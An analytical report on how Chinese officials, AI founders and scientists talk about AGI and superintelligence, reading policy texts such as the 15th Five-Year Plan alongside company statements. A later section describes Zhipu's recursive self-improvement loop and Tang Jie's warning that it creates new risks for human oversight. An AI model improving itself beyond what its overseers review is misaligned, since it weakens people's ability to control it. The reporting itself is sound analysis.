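The People's Daily article that explained the phrase equated general AI with human-like "strong AI" and placed it in its "early stages", which suggests that this choice is too simple. If ChatGPT and a human-level machine are early and late stages of one technology, the Politburo could endorse that technology without deciding how far China would take it, or by when. This would also explain why a trade newspaper wrote in 2024 that the industry had already entered the *tongyong* stage, while other writers used the same word for something still to come.

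Gao Wen's People's Daily article of February 2025 is easier to interpret. He described a transition from weak AI (弱人工智能) to strong AI (强人工智能). Both terms come from research and philosophy, and "strong AI" does not mean a versatile chatbot. Gao had written about AGI before, so he presumably knew what the term meant. His article is good evidence that someone the leadership has listened to expects human-level machines. It is weaker evidence of the leadership's own views, because Gao is a scientist who runs a state laboratory that would benefit from a national push, and because the transition he described could take three years or thirty.

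The official documents of mid-2025 support Johnson's view less than he thinks. At a June meeting to study Xi's latest instructions, the industry ministry told its units to plan general-purpose large models (通用大模型) together with industry-specific ones. Johnson takes this to mean that AGI had been "written into the operating system" of industrial policy, but Chinese companies were already selling general-purpose large models. He also says AI Plus has "AGI-linked targets", but the State Council's numerical targets for 2027 and 2030 are adoption rates for smart devices and agents.

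The provincial contests in Johnson's article have the same weakness. Inner Mongolia's "Tongzhi Cup" attracted more than 120 companies in December 2023, and days later a national contest in Anhui drew more than 300 project teams, with provincial subsidies for some winners who set up there. Both contests had "general AI" in their names, but they were for applications, which people can build only with existing technology.

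### Xi's "epoch-making" speech

On 20 January 2026 Xi told ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it with the Industrial Revolution and the early internet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. The commentator Zhao Minglan gives the Chinese phrase as 划时代技术变革 and writes that Xi described AI as the most striking (最为引人注目) of the new frontier technologies, which include quantum computing and biotechnology. Both accounts are second-hand, so the comparisons deserve more weight than the exact words.

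This speech fairly supports the view that Beijing is pursuing AGI. Xi ranks AI with the steam engine, so he expects a great deal from it. He also called for a "whole-of-nation" approach to technological bottlenecks, which is the system Johnson describes.

But Kyle Chan also compares AI to electricity and the internet, and he means a general-purpose technology that many countries can benefit from. A Party theorist could call AI epoch-making and still regard it as a tool, since Marxists date economic epochs by their tools. Xi also told the provinces that "we must not blindly or recklessly rush in all at once", and that they should not abandon old industries for new ones. He had made the same complaint about duplicated investment in July 2025. None of the reported remarks is about machines that match human abilities.

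### Twelve characters in the Five-Year Plan

The clause on general AI in the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) is twelve characters long, in a document of about 140 pages. It reads 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore paths for developing general AI", and is in the section on models and algorithms, the second section of chapter 12.

The clause is the second half of a sentence. In the first half, the drafters encourage innovation in multimodal models, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence. Multimodal models handle images and sound as well as text, embodied AI learns and acts through a real or simulated body, and in swarm intelligence many systems work as a group. In the next sentence, the drafters call for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models (行业专用模型) to advance together, and for valuable applications to drive their improvement.

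Qian argues from the contrast between the two sentences. If 通用人工智能 meant only general-purpose AI, it would be roughly another name for general-purpose large models, and the drafters would have had little reason to treat the two separately. Qian concludes that the weaker reading was safe in 2017 but no longer is. The verbs support this. Officials are to promote (推动) the large models and get them into use, but to explore (探索) paths for general AI, which they would not need to do if it were already on sale.

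This is the best textual argument for the strong reading of any of these documents. It also weakens part of Johnson's case, because if general AI and general-purpose large models are different things, the industry ministry's 2025 meeting on large models was not about AGI.

There are two good objections to Qian's reading. First, elsewhere in the plan, *tongyong* is the opposite of *zhuanyong* (专用), "specialised". The drafters use this pair for large models and for quantum computers, where they want both a fault-tolerant *tongyong* machine and scalable *zhuanyong* machines. In the quantum case, *tongyong* does not imply human-like thinking. Second, Chinese officials also explore "development paths" (发展路径) for things that already exist, such as rural tourism, so the phrase need not mean a path *to* something that nobody has built. On this reading, the drafters want researchers to work out how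 general-purpose AI should develop next, and then turn to existing products.

Neither objection is decisive. 通用人工智能 is the established Chinese name for AGI, so a drafter who meant AGI would have used this term. Even on the weak reading, the drafters are looking beyond the models now on the market, since otherwise there would be little to explore. A cautious paraphrase that fits both sentences is "explore how to develop AI that is more general than today's large models". That goes beyond building a better chatbot, but it is not a commitment to build a machine as capable as a person.

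English translations can make the clause sound more enthusiastic than it is. Euclera's has "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the Chinese has no word for "actively", and "towards" resolves an ambiguity in the original. Paul Triolo, who reads the clause as being about AGI, put "explore" in quotation marks in his comment for DigiChina.

The phrase may have come from the Beijing city government, whose measures of May 2023 include the line 探索通用人工智能新路径, which Johnson translates as "exploring new paths toward AGI", through embodied and brain-inspired systems. The national clause is the same except that it has "development" in place of "new". If the national drafters borrowed the line, they took it from officials who had new research routes in mind, which favours the strong reading.

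Qian thinks other parts of the passage came from scientists describing routes to AGI. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University had spoken about swarms of agents in a 2025 speech on AGI, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory had argued in 2024 for fusing generalist and specialist AI. The part about fusing generalist and specialist AI may have a more ordinary source, since the industry ministry was already pairing general and industry-specific models in June 2025.

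#### What the state has to do about it

The drafters attached no budget, deadline, target or responsible ministry to the clause. Other parts of the plan are far more definite.

| Subject | Chinese verb | What the drafters ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 采取超常规措施 (take extraordinary measures) | Decisive breakthroughs along the whole supply chain |
| Advanced 5G | 建设 (build) | 500,000 base stations |
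| Quantum computing | 研制 (develop) | A general-purpose computer that tolerates errors |
| Brain-inspired research | 构建 (build) | A brain-inspired general intelligence system |
| Very large AI computing clusters | 论证建设 (study whether to build) | Feasibility studies |
| General AI | 探索 (explore) | Paths for developing it |

"Explore" is among the weakest verbs a Chinese planner can use. The drafters also use it for giving schoolchildren spring and autumn holidays. Officials can meet an instruction to explore something by holding a conference, which would not satisfy an instruction to build base stations.

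AI is not among the fields that qualify for extraordinary measures, which are chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. It appears in the next section, on frontier science, where its tasks include better chips, new model architectures, interpretable algorithms and safety research, but not general AI. General AI is also missing from the list of future industries, which includes embodied AI, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. Plans for very large computing clusters are still at the stage of feasibility studies. Leaders who thought they were in a race to AGI, and that the race depended on compute, would probably be past that stage.

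The table's entry on brain research is 构建类脑通用智能系统, which Euclera translates as "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". It arguably comes closer to mentioning AGI than the clause on paths does, because its verb is "build", although Johanna Costigan wrote for DigiChina that the clause on paths is as close as the plan gets. The entry is also harder to interpret, because it omits the word for "artificial", the neighbouring tasks concern brain disease and equipment for monitoring nerve activity, and *tongyong* is ambiguous here too. The drafters may mean computers that have circuits imitating neurons and can run many kinds of program. Engineers have already built prototypes of such computers. The entry has no date or funding figure attached either.

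Money could still reach AGI research by other routes. Under the National People's Congress's plan, companies that lead state research projects will have more freedom over technical methods and spending, and a larger share of the main science funds will go to original and disruptive work. A company that believed its method led to AGI could use this money even if no official had decided to fund AGI. Triolo also points to bank loans. Those to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, but they cover all kinds of technology.

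Johnson had forecast "more prescriptive targets on compute, model capability, and agent deployment". The chapter with the AGI clause has no numerical targets for any of these, only a call for a better system of evaluating what models can do.

The clause's main practical effect may be to permit research aimed at AGI. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that were already interpreting AI Plus creatively to justify such research. Since March 2026, they have been able to cite a line in the country's central plan when they apply for grants.

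### Yu Xiaohui in *Qiushi*

In May 2026 *Qiushi* published an article on the frontier of AI by Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖), who heads the state-backed institute CAICT and is its deputy Party secretary. Yu writes that AI has reached a "human-like" (类人) or even "superhuman" (超人) level in some fields. An English version translates 类人 less literally, as "human-level". He also writes that AI is moving from "passive training" (被动训练) to "self-evolution" (自主进化).

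Yu explains this by saying that developers now release new versions of the best models every few weeks, where it used to take months, and that the models have grown to trillions of parameters. Out of context, his remark sounds like an announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun, but he does not describe AI designing its own successors in that passage. The qualification "in some fields" also matters, since a chess computer beat the world champion in 1997.

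Yu's view of competition also fits badly with a race to AGI. He thinks scaling still works but with diminishing returns, which makes efficiency more important. He adds that leading Chinese teams can often match or overtake a key technology within one or two development cycles. If a leader's advantage disappears that fast, coming second does little harm. In Yu's account of its policy, the Central Committee wants to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications (产业应用制高点), a phrase that also appears in the Five-Year Plan. Gao Wen had used the term more broadly, calling AI as a whole a strategic commanding height.

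Yu, who heads a government institute, does expect very capable AI. He describes a few people supervising hundreds or thousands of agents that do the work of teams of dozens or even a hundred people. His forecast shows that an official can predict major upheaval at work and still think of AI as a source of productivity.

Xi came closer to the language of AGI two months later, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He asked how humans can get along with "thinking machines", according to Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). A leader who saw AI purely as a tool would be unlikely to put it that way, though this was one of four rhetorical questions, and Xinhua reports no date for when such machines might arrive. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took Xi's attendance as a signal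 that Beijing was raising AI from a technology priority to a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. AI could be such a pillar without becoming AGI, since oil and chips have also been pillars of geopolitical strategy.

### The founders whom leaders have met

Chinese leaders have met two founders who talk about AGI, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Yan Junjie of MiniMax, a Shanghai company that makes multimodal models. Liang had said AGI was his company's goal before he met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, so Li's staff almost certainly knew. This suggests that the leadership knows what DeepSeek is trying to build and doesn't object.

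Leaders meet many firms, so it is harder to infer that they share the goal. DeepSeek had just become famous around the world, which is enough to explain the invitation, and the work report Li was preparing turned out to be about applications. Yan's case is even more ambiguous. He has said AGI is inherently multimodal, but Qian reports that his Chinese peers widely see MiniMax as a purely commercial company with no AGI ambition. Leaders who met him may just have wanted to hear from a successful AI business.

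These meetings would be stronger evidence if leaders had chosen the founders for their views on AGI, or if DeepSeek had received something that only a belief in AGI could explain, such as priority access to the country's best chips. Johnson similarly infers the state's view from a company's. He cites Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty in September 2025, to show that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". But the chief executive does not speak for the Party, and Alibaba sells cloud computing, which could give him a commercial reason to promote AGI.

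### An aim without a date

The Five-Year Plan is strong evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI, at least at low intensity, because in it the state tells researchers to look for ways to more general AI. But the plan doesn't support Johnson's claim that AGI is a "top-priority project", since it reserves extraordinary measures for fields such as chips and machine tools. Qian, who made the best argument for a strong reading of the plan's clause on general AI, describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Johnson's case would be much stronger if general AI were among the major science projects for 2035 that the plan promises, and had a budget.

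None of the texts gives a date for AGI. Johnson ties it to milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035, but these are AI Plus's dates for AI adoption and an "intelligent economy". The Five-Year Plan is slightly better evidence of when officials expect AGI. It runs to 2030, and officials who thought AGI likely by then would have had reason to plan for more than exploring paths to it. Like AI Plus, the plan also calls for AI to create jobs, which again suggests that officials did not think AGI likely by 2030.

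Even this is weak evidence. The drafters may have disagreed with each other. The plan also leaves companies in charge of much of the country's innovation, so a leader could expect AGI by 2030 and consider it the companies' responsibility. These documents are consistent with Xi expecting AGI in 2029 or in 2050.

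## Company founders who expect AGI or superintelligence

The heads of China's AI companies talk about AGI much more directly than the country's planners do. Several say they are building it, and the heads of three companies have set out the steps they expect. Company heads almost never give a date. Because they have shares and services to sell, it is useful to check what they say against what they spend money on and what they decline to build.

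### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and the hedge fund that financed it, rarely speaks in public. In May 2026 he met privately with potential investors for nearly four hours, and in July a transcript leaked. Reporters at National Business Daily published long extracts in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) ("What did Liang Wenfeng discuss at his closed-door meeting of 3 hours 44 minutes?"). DeepSeek did not officially confirm the transcript, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026), but an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told the National Business Daily reporters that it was genuine.

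Liang compares the development of AI to a staircase:

1. **Chain of thought**, the step of 2025, in which a model reasons at length before it answers.
2. **Agents**, the step of 2026.
3. **Continual learning**, in which a model goes on learning after its makers have finished training it.
4. **A "singularity"**, at which a model can do almost everything people can, including developing its own next version.
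5. **Embodied AI**, which does housework and looks after old people.

The fourth step is AGI in the usual sense. Liang expects recursive self-improvement to come with it, because a machine that can do nearly all human work can also do AI research.

Liang thinks the missing piece is continual learning. In a collection of 52 remarks from the meeting, published by the Chinese outlet Elsewhere, he says AI already has enough taste and intuition. A human employee learns how a company works over months, but someone has to give a model all the context for a task. Liang considers that almost impossible, so he doesn't think AI can replace employees yet. When an investor asked when the breakthrough would come, he said the whole world was working on it and that it might take several techniques.

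Liang firmly believes in scaling. He says only a lack of compute keeps DeepSeek from building larger models, and that talk in Silicon Valley of scaling reaching its limits doesn't apply to Chinese companies, which are nowhere near them. This is a good reason for DeepSeek to keep scaling, but it isn't evidence that scaling leads to AGI, since American companies have more compute and would reach any limit first. Liang's staircase also requires more than scaling, because nobody has yet found a good method for the third step.

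Liang Wenfeng sets a high bar for AGI. According to 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) ("Highlights of Liang Wenfeng's 30,000-character financing meeting"), he thought Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones in China within the year, but added that this "is not yet AGI".

Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek will not make 3D or video generators, or world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. He said world models have little to do with how intelligent a system can become, and called multimodality a component that matters for products. This is a change of emphasis from 2025, when, Qian reports, Liang named multimodality as one of DeepSeek's three bets on reaching AGI. The other two were mathematics and code, and natural language.

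### Zhipu

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, discussed superintelligence before most of its rivals. ChinaTalk reported that by early 2025 its founder, Tang Jie, had said the company was doing research on "superintelligence and superalignment". Superalignment is the problem of keeping an AI much smarter than people in line with what people want. Tang also said the company had to plan for AGI "based on large models". Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, was vaguer in a podcast interview that Chan quoted in February 2026, saying that Zhipu's original purpose was to explore what AGI ultimately is. In July 2026 Tang announced a programme of AGI research in a letter to staff, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026).

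When Zhipu presented its half-year results on 31 August 2026, Tang answered analysts who had asked why it had released three updates in a row on the same base model, which has about 745 billion parameters and finished training in January. He said that scaling was "the key path to higher intelligence" but that enlarging the model was only one way to scale. Chinese developers generally train on 30 to 50 trillion tokens (fragments of words), he said, and with that much data extra parameters bring limited gains. Zhipu was putting more of its compute into post-training, in which a finished base model practises tasks and the training process rewards success.

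Most of that practice is in coding. Tang chose coding because results are easy to check, according to National Business Daily. A computer can test whether a program works, so a model can attempt thousands of problems without a person marking each one. Tang hopes that skills such as splitting up a long task, using tools and recovering from mistakes will carry over to other work, and Zhipu is trying this first in cybersecurity. The approach depends on that transfer because much intellectual work can't be checked so easily.

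At the same event, Tang's colleague Liu Debing divided AI progress into five stages: chat, coding, agents, "co-work" and finally "autonomous AI" that evolves by itself. Zhipu says it is still expanding from coding into agents and co-work. It has not said when it expects to reach autonomous AI.

### Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent

Yang Zhilin has said he named Moonshot after the ambition to reach AGI. By early 2025 he had called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". This suggests he didn't think AGI was fifty years away, though it isn't quite a forecast. In September 2026 Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Moonshot's stated goals were AGI and globalisation.

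By early 2025, Yan Junjie of MiniMax had compared developing AGI to the Long March, the Red Army's year-long retreat across China in the 1930s, which most marchers did not survive. The comparison suggests that he expected the work to be slow and difficult.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has described world models as one path to AGI and a way to "explore the frontier of AI's cognitive ability", in Qian's translation. Liang, by contrast, regards them as a distraction. Qian reports that Tencent has also invested heavily in world models. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, is better known for his remarks on self-improvement and on how fast China can copy others than for any prediction about AGI.

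### Alibaba's three stages to superintelligence

Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), Alibaba's chief executive, has made stronger public claims about AGI than any of the founders. In early 2025 he said that Alibaba's ultimate goal was AGI, which he defined as AI with more than 80% of human capabilities. He argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry, because wages make up half of the world's GDP.

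In September 2025, in a speech to a developer conference in Hangzhou, Wu defined AGI less commercially, as "an intelligent system with human-level general cognitive abilities", in Chan's translation. He said that the industry regarded its arrival as certain, which is slightly weaker than calling it certain himself. Speaking for Alibaba, he said that AI "will certainly not stop at AGI" and would go on to become superintelligence, able to surpass people and improve itself.

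He described three stages on the way there:

- **The emergence of intelligence**, when AI learns from people. The internet had put most written human knowledge into digital form, and large models trained on it learned to converse and then to reason.
- **Autonomous action**, when AI assists people. A person sets a goal, and the system breaks it into steps and uses software tools to carry them out. Wu thought that AI had reached this stage by 2025.
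- **Self-iteration**, when AI surpasses people. It learns from the world directly and takes over the work of improving itself.

Wu argued that the third stage requires raw data from the physical world, because a model trained on a fixed collection of data, however large, can learn only from what people have already expressed. AI would get that data as it spreads into more real settings, and could then build its own training infrastructure, improve its data pipelines and upgrade its own architecture. Every interaction would act as a small round of training, and after enough rounds, Wu said, AI would exceed the intelligence it started with.

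A system that learns from every interaction can still level off, as people do at most skills, and Wu gave no reason to think that each improvement would make the next one easier. He also didn't estimate how long any stage would last. He was optimistic about what would follow the third stage. A Guardian article, *China lags behind US at AI frontier but could quickly catch up*, quotes him as saying that superintelligence could produce "super scientists" and "full-stack super engineers" who would tackle unsolved problems.

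### When they expect it

Chan observed in February 2026 that Chinese technology leaders do not give the "shockingly fast timelines" common among American executives. Their statements since then haven't changed this. In May, Liang said he could certainly achieve AGI as long as he kept his team together, but he didn't say when.

Less senior people have been more specific. In 2025 a senior DeepSeek researcher warned that AI could take over human work in the next 10 to 20 years. Another DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run efficiently on a chip. In a September 2026 blog post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he predicted that kernels written by AI would probably be as good as his within six months to a year. Kernel writing is a narrow skill with results that are easy to measure, so his prediction is compatible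 with AGI arriving much later. But the post was about how people might live alongside AI with superhuman abilities, a possibility he evidently took seriously.

The founders may have no date in mind because they don't know how long the unsolved problems will take. Announcing a date could also be politically awkward. Liu cut short his description of an AI-enabled communist society because he worried that censors would block it. A prominent founder who announced that machines would replace most office workers by 2030 would be taking a larger risk. So the lack of dates is better evidence that these companies are cautious in public than that they privately expect AGI to be far away.

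### Self-improvement with robots, and without them

In her ChinaTalk essay, written after the Five-Year Plan came out in March 2026, Qian argued that Chinese ideas of AI self-improvement differ from American ones. The leading American labs expect AI to take over coding and then research. Sam Altman of OpenAI has set 2028 as the target for AI that builds its own successor. Qian wrote that Chinese companies and scientists more often picture self-improvement as a loop that runs through the physical world.

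Her main example is Zhang Peng, who described his approach in an interview before Zhipu's stock-market listing in January 2026. Zhang would first build a "brain" that handles language and images and understands physical surroundings. He would then give it hands and feet, so that it could predict the effects of its actions and try them out. Developers would use the results as a training signal to modify the model. Wu's third stage has much the same structure.

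This kind of loop is slow. A company can run ten thousand copies of a coding agent at once, and many of their experiments finish in minutes. To practise folding laundry ten thousand times in an afternoon, it would need thousands of robots, each limited by how fast it can move. Progress might be steady for years without ever becoming an explosion. Qian suggests that chip shortages and manufacturing strength helped make this view attractive in China, and that sincere belief and self-interest probably developed together.

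By the autumn of 2026 her description no longer fitted Zhipu. In September the company told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it was raising about HK$39.3 billion and would spend some of it on "fully self training" (完全自训练). It defined this as training the next GLM, its main model, in an environment that the previous GLM had built. The loop has three parts, which 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* ("Zhipu gives an early glimpse of GLM-6.0") summarises from the filing:

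- **Data.** Models produce training material by competing with each other, and other models and automatic checks filter it. People inspect samples.
- **Environments.** Agents collect real tasks, attempt them, write the programs that check the answers and confirm that each task is solvable.
- **Infrastructure.** The model helps to rewrite the software that trains and runs it.

None of these needs a robot. This is close to the American idea, and Zhipu used the English term "Recursive Self-Improvement" for it.

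A few days later Tang described a small working example of the third part. In two weeks, a version called GLM-5.3-Flash had roughly tripled the amount of text that the system running it can process in a given time. The system uses more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Yicai reports that an agent based on the related model GLM-5.3 did most of the work. In one case the agent traced a delay through two programming languages to a lock that had never been released. The fix cut an overhead of more than 30% to below 1%.

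Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, "but the smallest loop already exists", according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Tang Jie writes that Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of RSI"). People still chose the goals, built the tests and reviewed risky changes. Tang is right to be cautious, because the agent made the model cheaper to run but no more intelligent. Tripling throughput frees compute for experiments that might lead to a better model, but a company can't remove the same bottleneck twice. The loop would become recursive only if each new model found improvements that the previous one couldn't.

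The engineers' main difficulty was giving the agent feedback. It usually got stuck because it didn't know why performance had fallen, and a full test took hours. The team had to build quick, local checks that showed whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going and which option was faster under which conditions. So even a loop made entirely of software can be slow if the only way to judge a change is a long experiment. This matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because training a new large model is a very long experiment.

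Yicai reports that each task the agent completes, together with its checks, can become an exercise for training the agent's successor. In November, Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, as Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*.

Tencent's Yao Shunyu has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to a November 2026 post by the blogger Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs). It is plain in that programmers already use AI to write the software that trains AI. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Qian points out that neither organisation called this recursive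 self-improvement. She warned that Chinese labs might build the same loop as American labs without using the American term for it, though Zhipu has since used the term.

Liang's staircase also fits the American idea better than Qian's account of the Chinese one. Liang puts self-improvement before embodied AI, so intelligence develops in software first and then moves into robots. But in Elsewhere's version of his remarks, he describes a "gradual" singularity (渐进的奇点), in which AI speeds up AI research but progress is slower than in an intelligence explosion.

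### Founders and investors who doubted it

Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, was the most prominent doubter in ChinaTalk's early-2025 debate. He had said that "today's most powerful AI is far from AGI" and that nobody yet knew how to reach AGI. Liang also says that today's models are not AGI and that the next step is unsolved. Unlike Li, he concentrates on that step and treats products as by-products.

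Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has a different goal for AI. In Qian's summary, he thinks China should use it to solve practical development problems, and he associates AGI with American interest in philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. Huawei can still profit from Chinese companies that believe in AGI, because many of them want to buy its chips.

Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI had backed away from foundation models (the large general models on which other products run) by early 2025. This is mostly evidence about costs, though people sometimes read it as doubt about AGI. A small company can expect AGI and still conclude that it can't afford to compete with Alibaba to build it.

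Investors have changed their views on AGI more than founders have. In early 2024 the venture capitalist Allen Zhu (Zhu Xiaohu) called believers in AGI "delusional" and saw no point in dealing with China's generative-AI start-ups. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's success, he said, "DeepSeek is almost making me believe in AGI." He stopped short of saying he believed in it, and he was impressed by one company's performance rather than a new argument about where large models lead.

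Investors have put much more money into Chinese AI start-ups since early 2025, when ChinaTalk noted that no major one was worth more than $3.3 billion, with the possible exception of DeepSeek. ChinaTalk took this as a sign that investors did not believe in AGI. In July 2026 Zhipu raised about $4 billion in a single share sale. DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan in June, its first outside money. Its investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national AI industry fund, according to 郑 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出* ("Contents of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour meeting with investors leak"). By July DeepSeek was seeking more at a valuation of about $71 billion.

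ChinaTalk's argument from a lack of investment no longer holds, but the new investment doesn't show that investors expect AGI. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu's revenue from its open platform and from selling access to its models was 28 times what it had been a year earlier. An investor could buy the shares for that growth alone.

### Do they mean it?

In a 2025 interview with an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies, the writer Afra Wang suggested that Chinese founders probably use the term AGI for prestige and government subsidies. The engineer, identified only as H in Wang's *Topology of "China AI"*, agreed, and could name only one person in the industry who was truly committed to AGI, Liang. H is a single anonymous source who works for a competitor of several of these companies. Wang also defined AGI as superintelligence in her question, which set a higher bar for counting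 someone as committed.

H trusted Liang because, by H's account, Liang is certain that AGI must be "sparse", like the brain, which uses little energy. In a sparse model, only a small share of the parameters is active for each word, and DeepSeek has designed its models this way for years. But sparse models also need less compute to run, so a company short of compute would want them whatever it believed about the brain.

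Liang's willingness to forgo income and invest his own money is better evidence, because a founder who used AGI only as a slogan would have little reason to do either. He told the investors that he could raise DeepSeek's prices by half, or even double them, without losing much demand, and that he sets them so that a batch of servers pays for itself in ten months. He has stayed out of video generation and says he has put little effort into the company's chatbot. He also put about 20 billion yuan into the June funding round, more than any other investor.

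Liang's statements call for some caution because he was asking for money when he made them, and DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in 2027. He also pointed out that low prices hurt rivals, so they may serve a commercial purpose. He thinks that if progress stopped, selling access to DeepSeek's existing models could support a listed company on its own, so losing his expensive bet on AGI wouldn't ruin him.

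Zhipu is harder to judge. It spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue of 954 million, and lost 2.07 billion. That is a serious commitment to research, but the coding models that Tang considers a path to AGI are also what Zhipu's customers pay for. The company might have spent the money in much the same way if it cared only about sales.

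Zhipu's stock-market filing adds a little evidence. It deserves more weight than a podcast because companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors about how they will use their money. The filing allocates 60% of the September money, about HK$23.5 billion, to self-training, the next base model, and the computing infrastructure to train that model and serve customers. It gives no separate figure for self-training, so Chinese press reports overstated the amount when they said the whole 60% was for recursive self-improvement.

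The timing of Zhipu's announcements also gives reason to suspect that they were meant to lift its share price. Tang's letter about AGI research became public four days after the July share sale, and his post about the smallest loop came within a week of the September filing. If that was the aim, it didn't work for long. Zhipu listed in January at HK$116.20 a share and sold new shares in July at HK$1,588, nearly fourteen times as much, but by the September fundraising the price had fallen to HK$793.

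Wu has the clearest commercial motive, since Alibaba sells cloud computing. In early 2025 the company committed more than 380 billion yuan over three years to cloud and AI hardware, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade. This commitment shows that Alibaba expects enormous demand for AI, but that demand could come from ordinary business customers without AGI.

MiniMax's peers see it as purely commercial, and Yan's statements alone don't show that they are wrong. There is little evidence about Moonshot beyond what Yang says. The evidence of sincere belief is good for Liang, fair for Tang and weak for the rest. Zhu Songchun complains that most company people use AGI to raise funds. That may be true of many of them, but a fundraising motive doesn't explain what DeepSeek has turned down.

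### AGI without superintelligence

In his November 2026 post, Thibodeau wrote that Chinese AI companies are starting to be, or already are, "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". He seems to mean that they expect AI as capable as people but haven't absorbed the idea of AI far more capable than people. He presented this as an impression and added that opinion could shift quickly.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong about Alibaba. Wu said that AI would go beyond human level and devoted his best-known speech to what comes next. Tang was talking about superintelligence by early 2025. In the October 2025 NBC News article *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, Helen Toner said that some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had been interested in both AGI and superintelligence "for a long time".

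Thibodeau's impression better describes what these people choose to dwell on. Liang expects AI that can design its own successor, which is where most theories of superintelligence begin, but the last stage he describes is a robot that does housework. He also guesses that AI might eventually account for a tenth of GDP. That could be consistent with very powerful AI if competition made it cheap, but he is picturing the future as a businessman would. Wu imagines superintelligence as a workforce of brilliant scientists and engineers, still working on problems that people care about.

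Wang reached a similar view after visiting Chinese labs in the spring of 2026. In *Mandate of AI*, she describes researchers who focused on the technology "with almost monastic intensity" but, unlike many in Silicon Valley, did not seem to feel responsible for thinking about humanity's fate. Liu Shengyu's blog post is an exception, although his main worry was that a few companies would control the most advanced AI.

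The founders may not have thought it through, or they may have done so and expect self-improvement to be slow. If each new model takes months to train and needs more chips than the last, AI could pass human level and keep improving at a pace people can follow. Liang's description of the singularity as "gradual" suggests that he holds the second view. He could then expect superintelligence eventually without seeing a need to prepare for it now, and to outsiders he would look much like someone who doesn't expect it.

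## Scientists who expect general intelligence by a route other than large models

Liang Wenfeng thinks that large models lack one important ability, continual learning, and that somebody will find a way to add it. Some of China's most senior AI scientists think the models lack much more. These scientists also expect general intelligence but doubt that companies will reach it by making language models bigger, and a few have spent years building alternatives.

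### The critics and their complaints

Hannas and colleagues collected these views for CSET in January 2025. Most of the scientists they quote hold senior posts. Huang Tiejun founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. Xu Bo directs the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Pu Muming runs a brain-science centre at the same academy. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, leads an institute at Tsinghua University.

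These scientists make overlapping criticisms of large models. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, said that the models use too much data and computing power, lose old skills when they learn new ones, reason poorly, and don't know when or why they are wrong. Zhang Yaqin said that they don't truly understand the physical world. Zhu Songchun said that nobody can interpret them and that they lack causal and mathematical reasoning. He compared the achievements of China's large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

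The critics disagree about whether to keep large models. Zhu considers them a dead end, while Huang and Pu would keep them and add bodies or brain-like parts. Tang Jie of Zhipu also appears among the critics because he said that scaling doesn't guarantee AGI and that models should be "embodied in the world". But he also thought scaling "still has a long way to go", and his company has since bet heavily on large models.

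Hannas and colleagues looked for the same doubts in scientific papers. They found 78 papers by Chinese researchers since 2021 that mention both general AI and language models, discarded 15 as off topic, and picked 24 of the rest as examples of work on the models' defects. Many of the 24 are attempts to improve large models, not replace them. Tang and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin co-wrote one of them. The collection is good evidence that eminent scientists doubt language models will be enough *by themselves*, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree. Several founders, including Liang and Alibaba's Eddie Wu, share this more limited doubt.

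Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978, divides AI into three generations, according to a summary by Logogram. In the first, experts wrote rules, and the programs were rigid. In the second, which includes today's large models, machines learn from data, and the resulting systems are fragile and hard to control or explain. A third generation would combine the two approaches, drawing on knowledge, data, algorithms and compute. A hospital system of this kind might use a neural network to read a scan and written medical rules to block a dangerous prescription.

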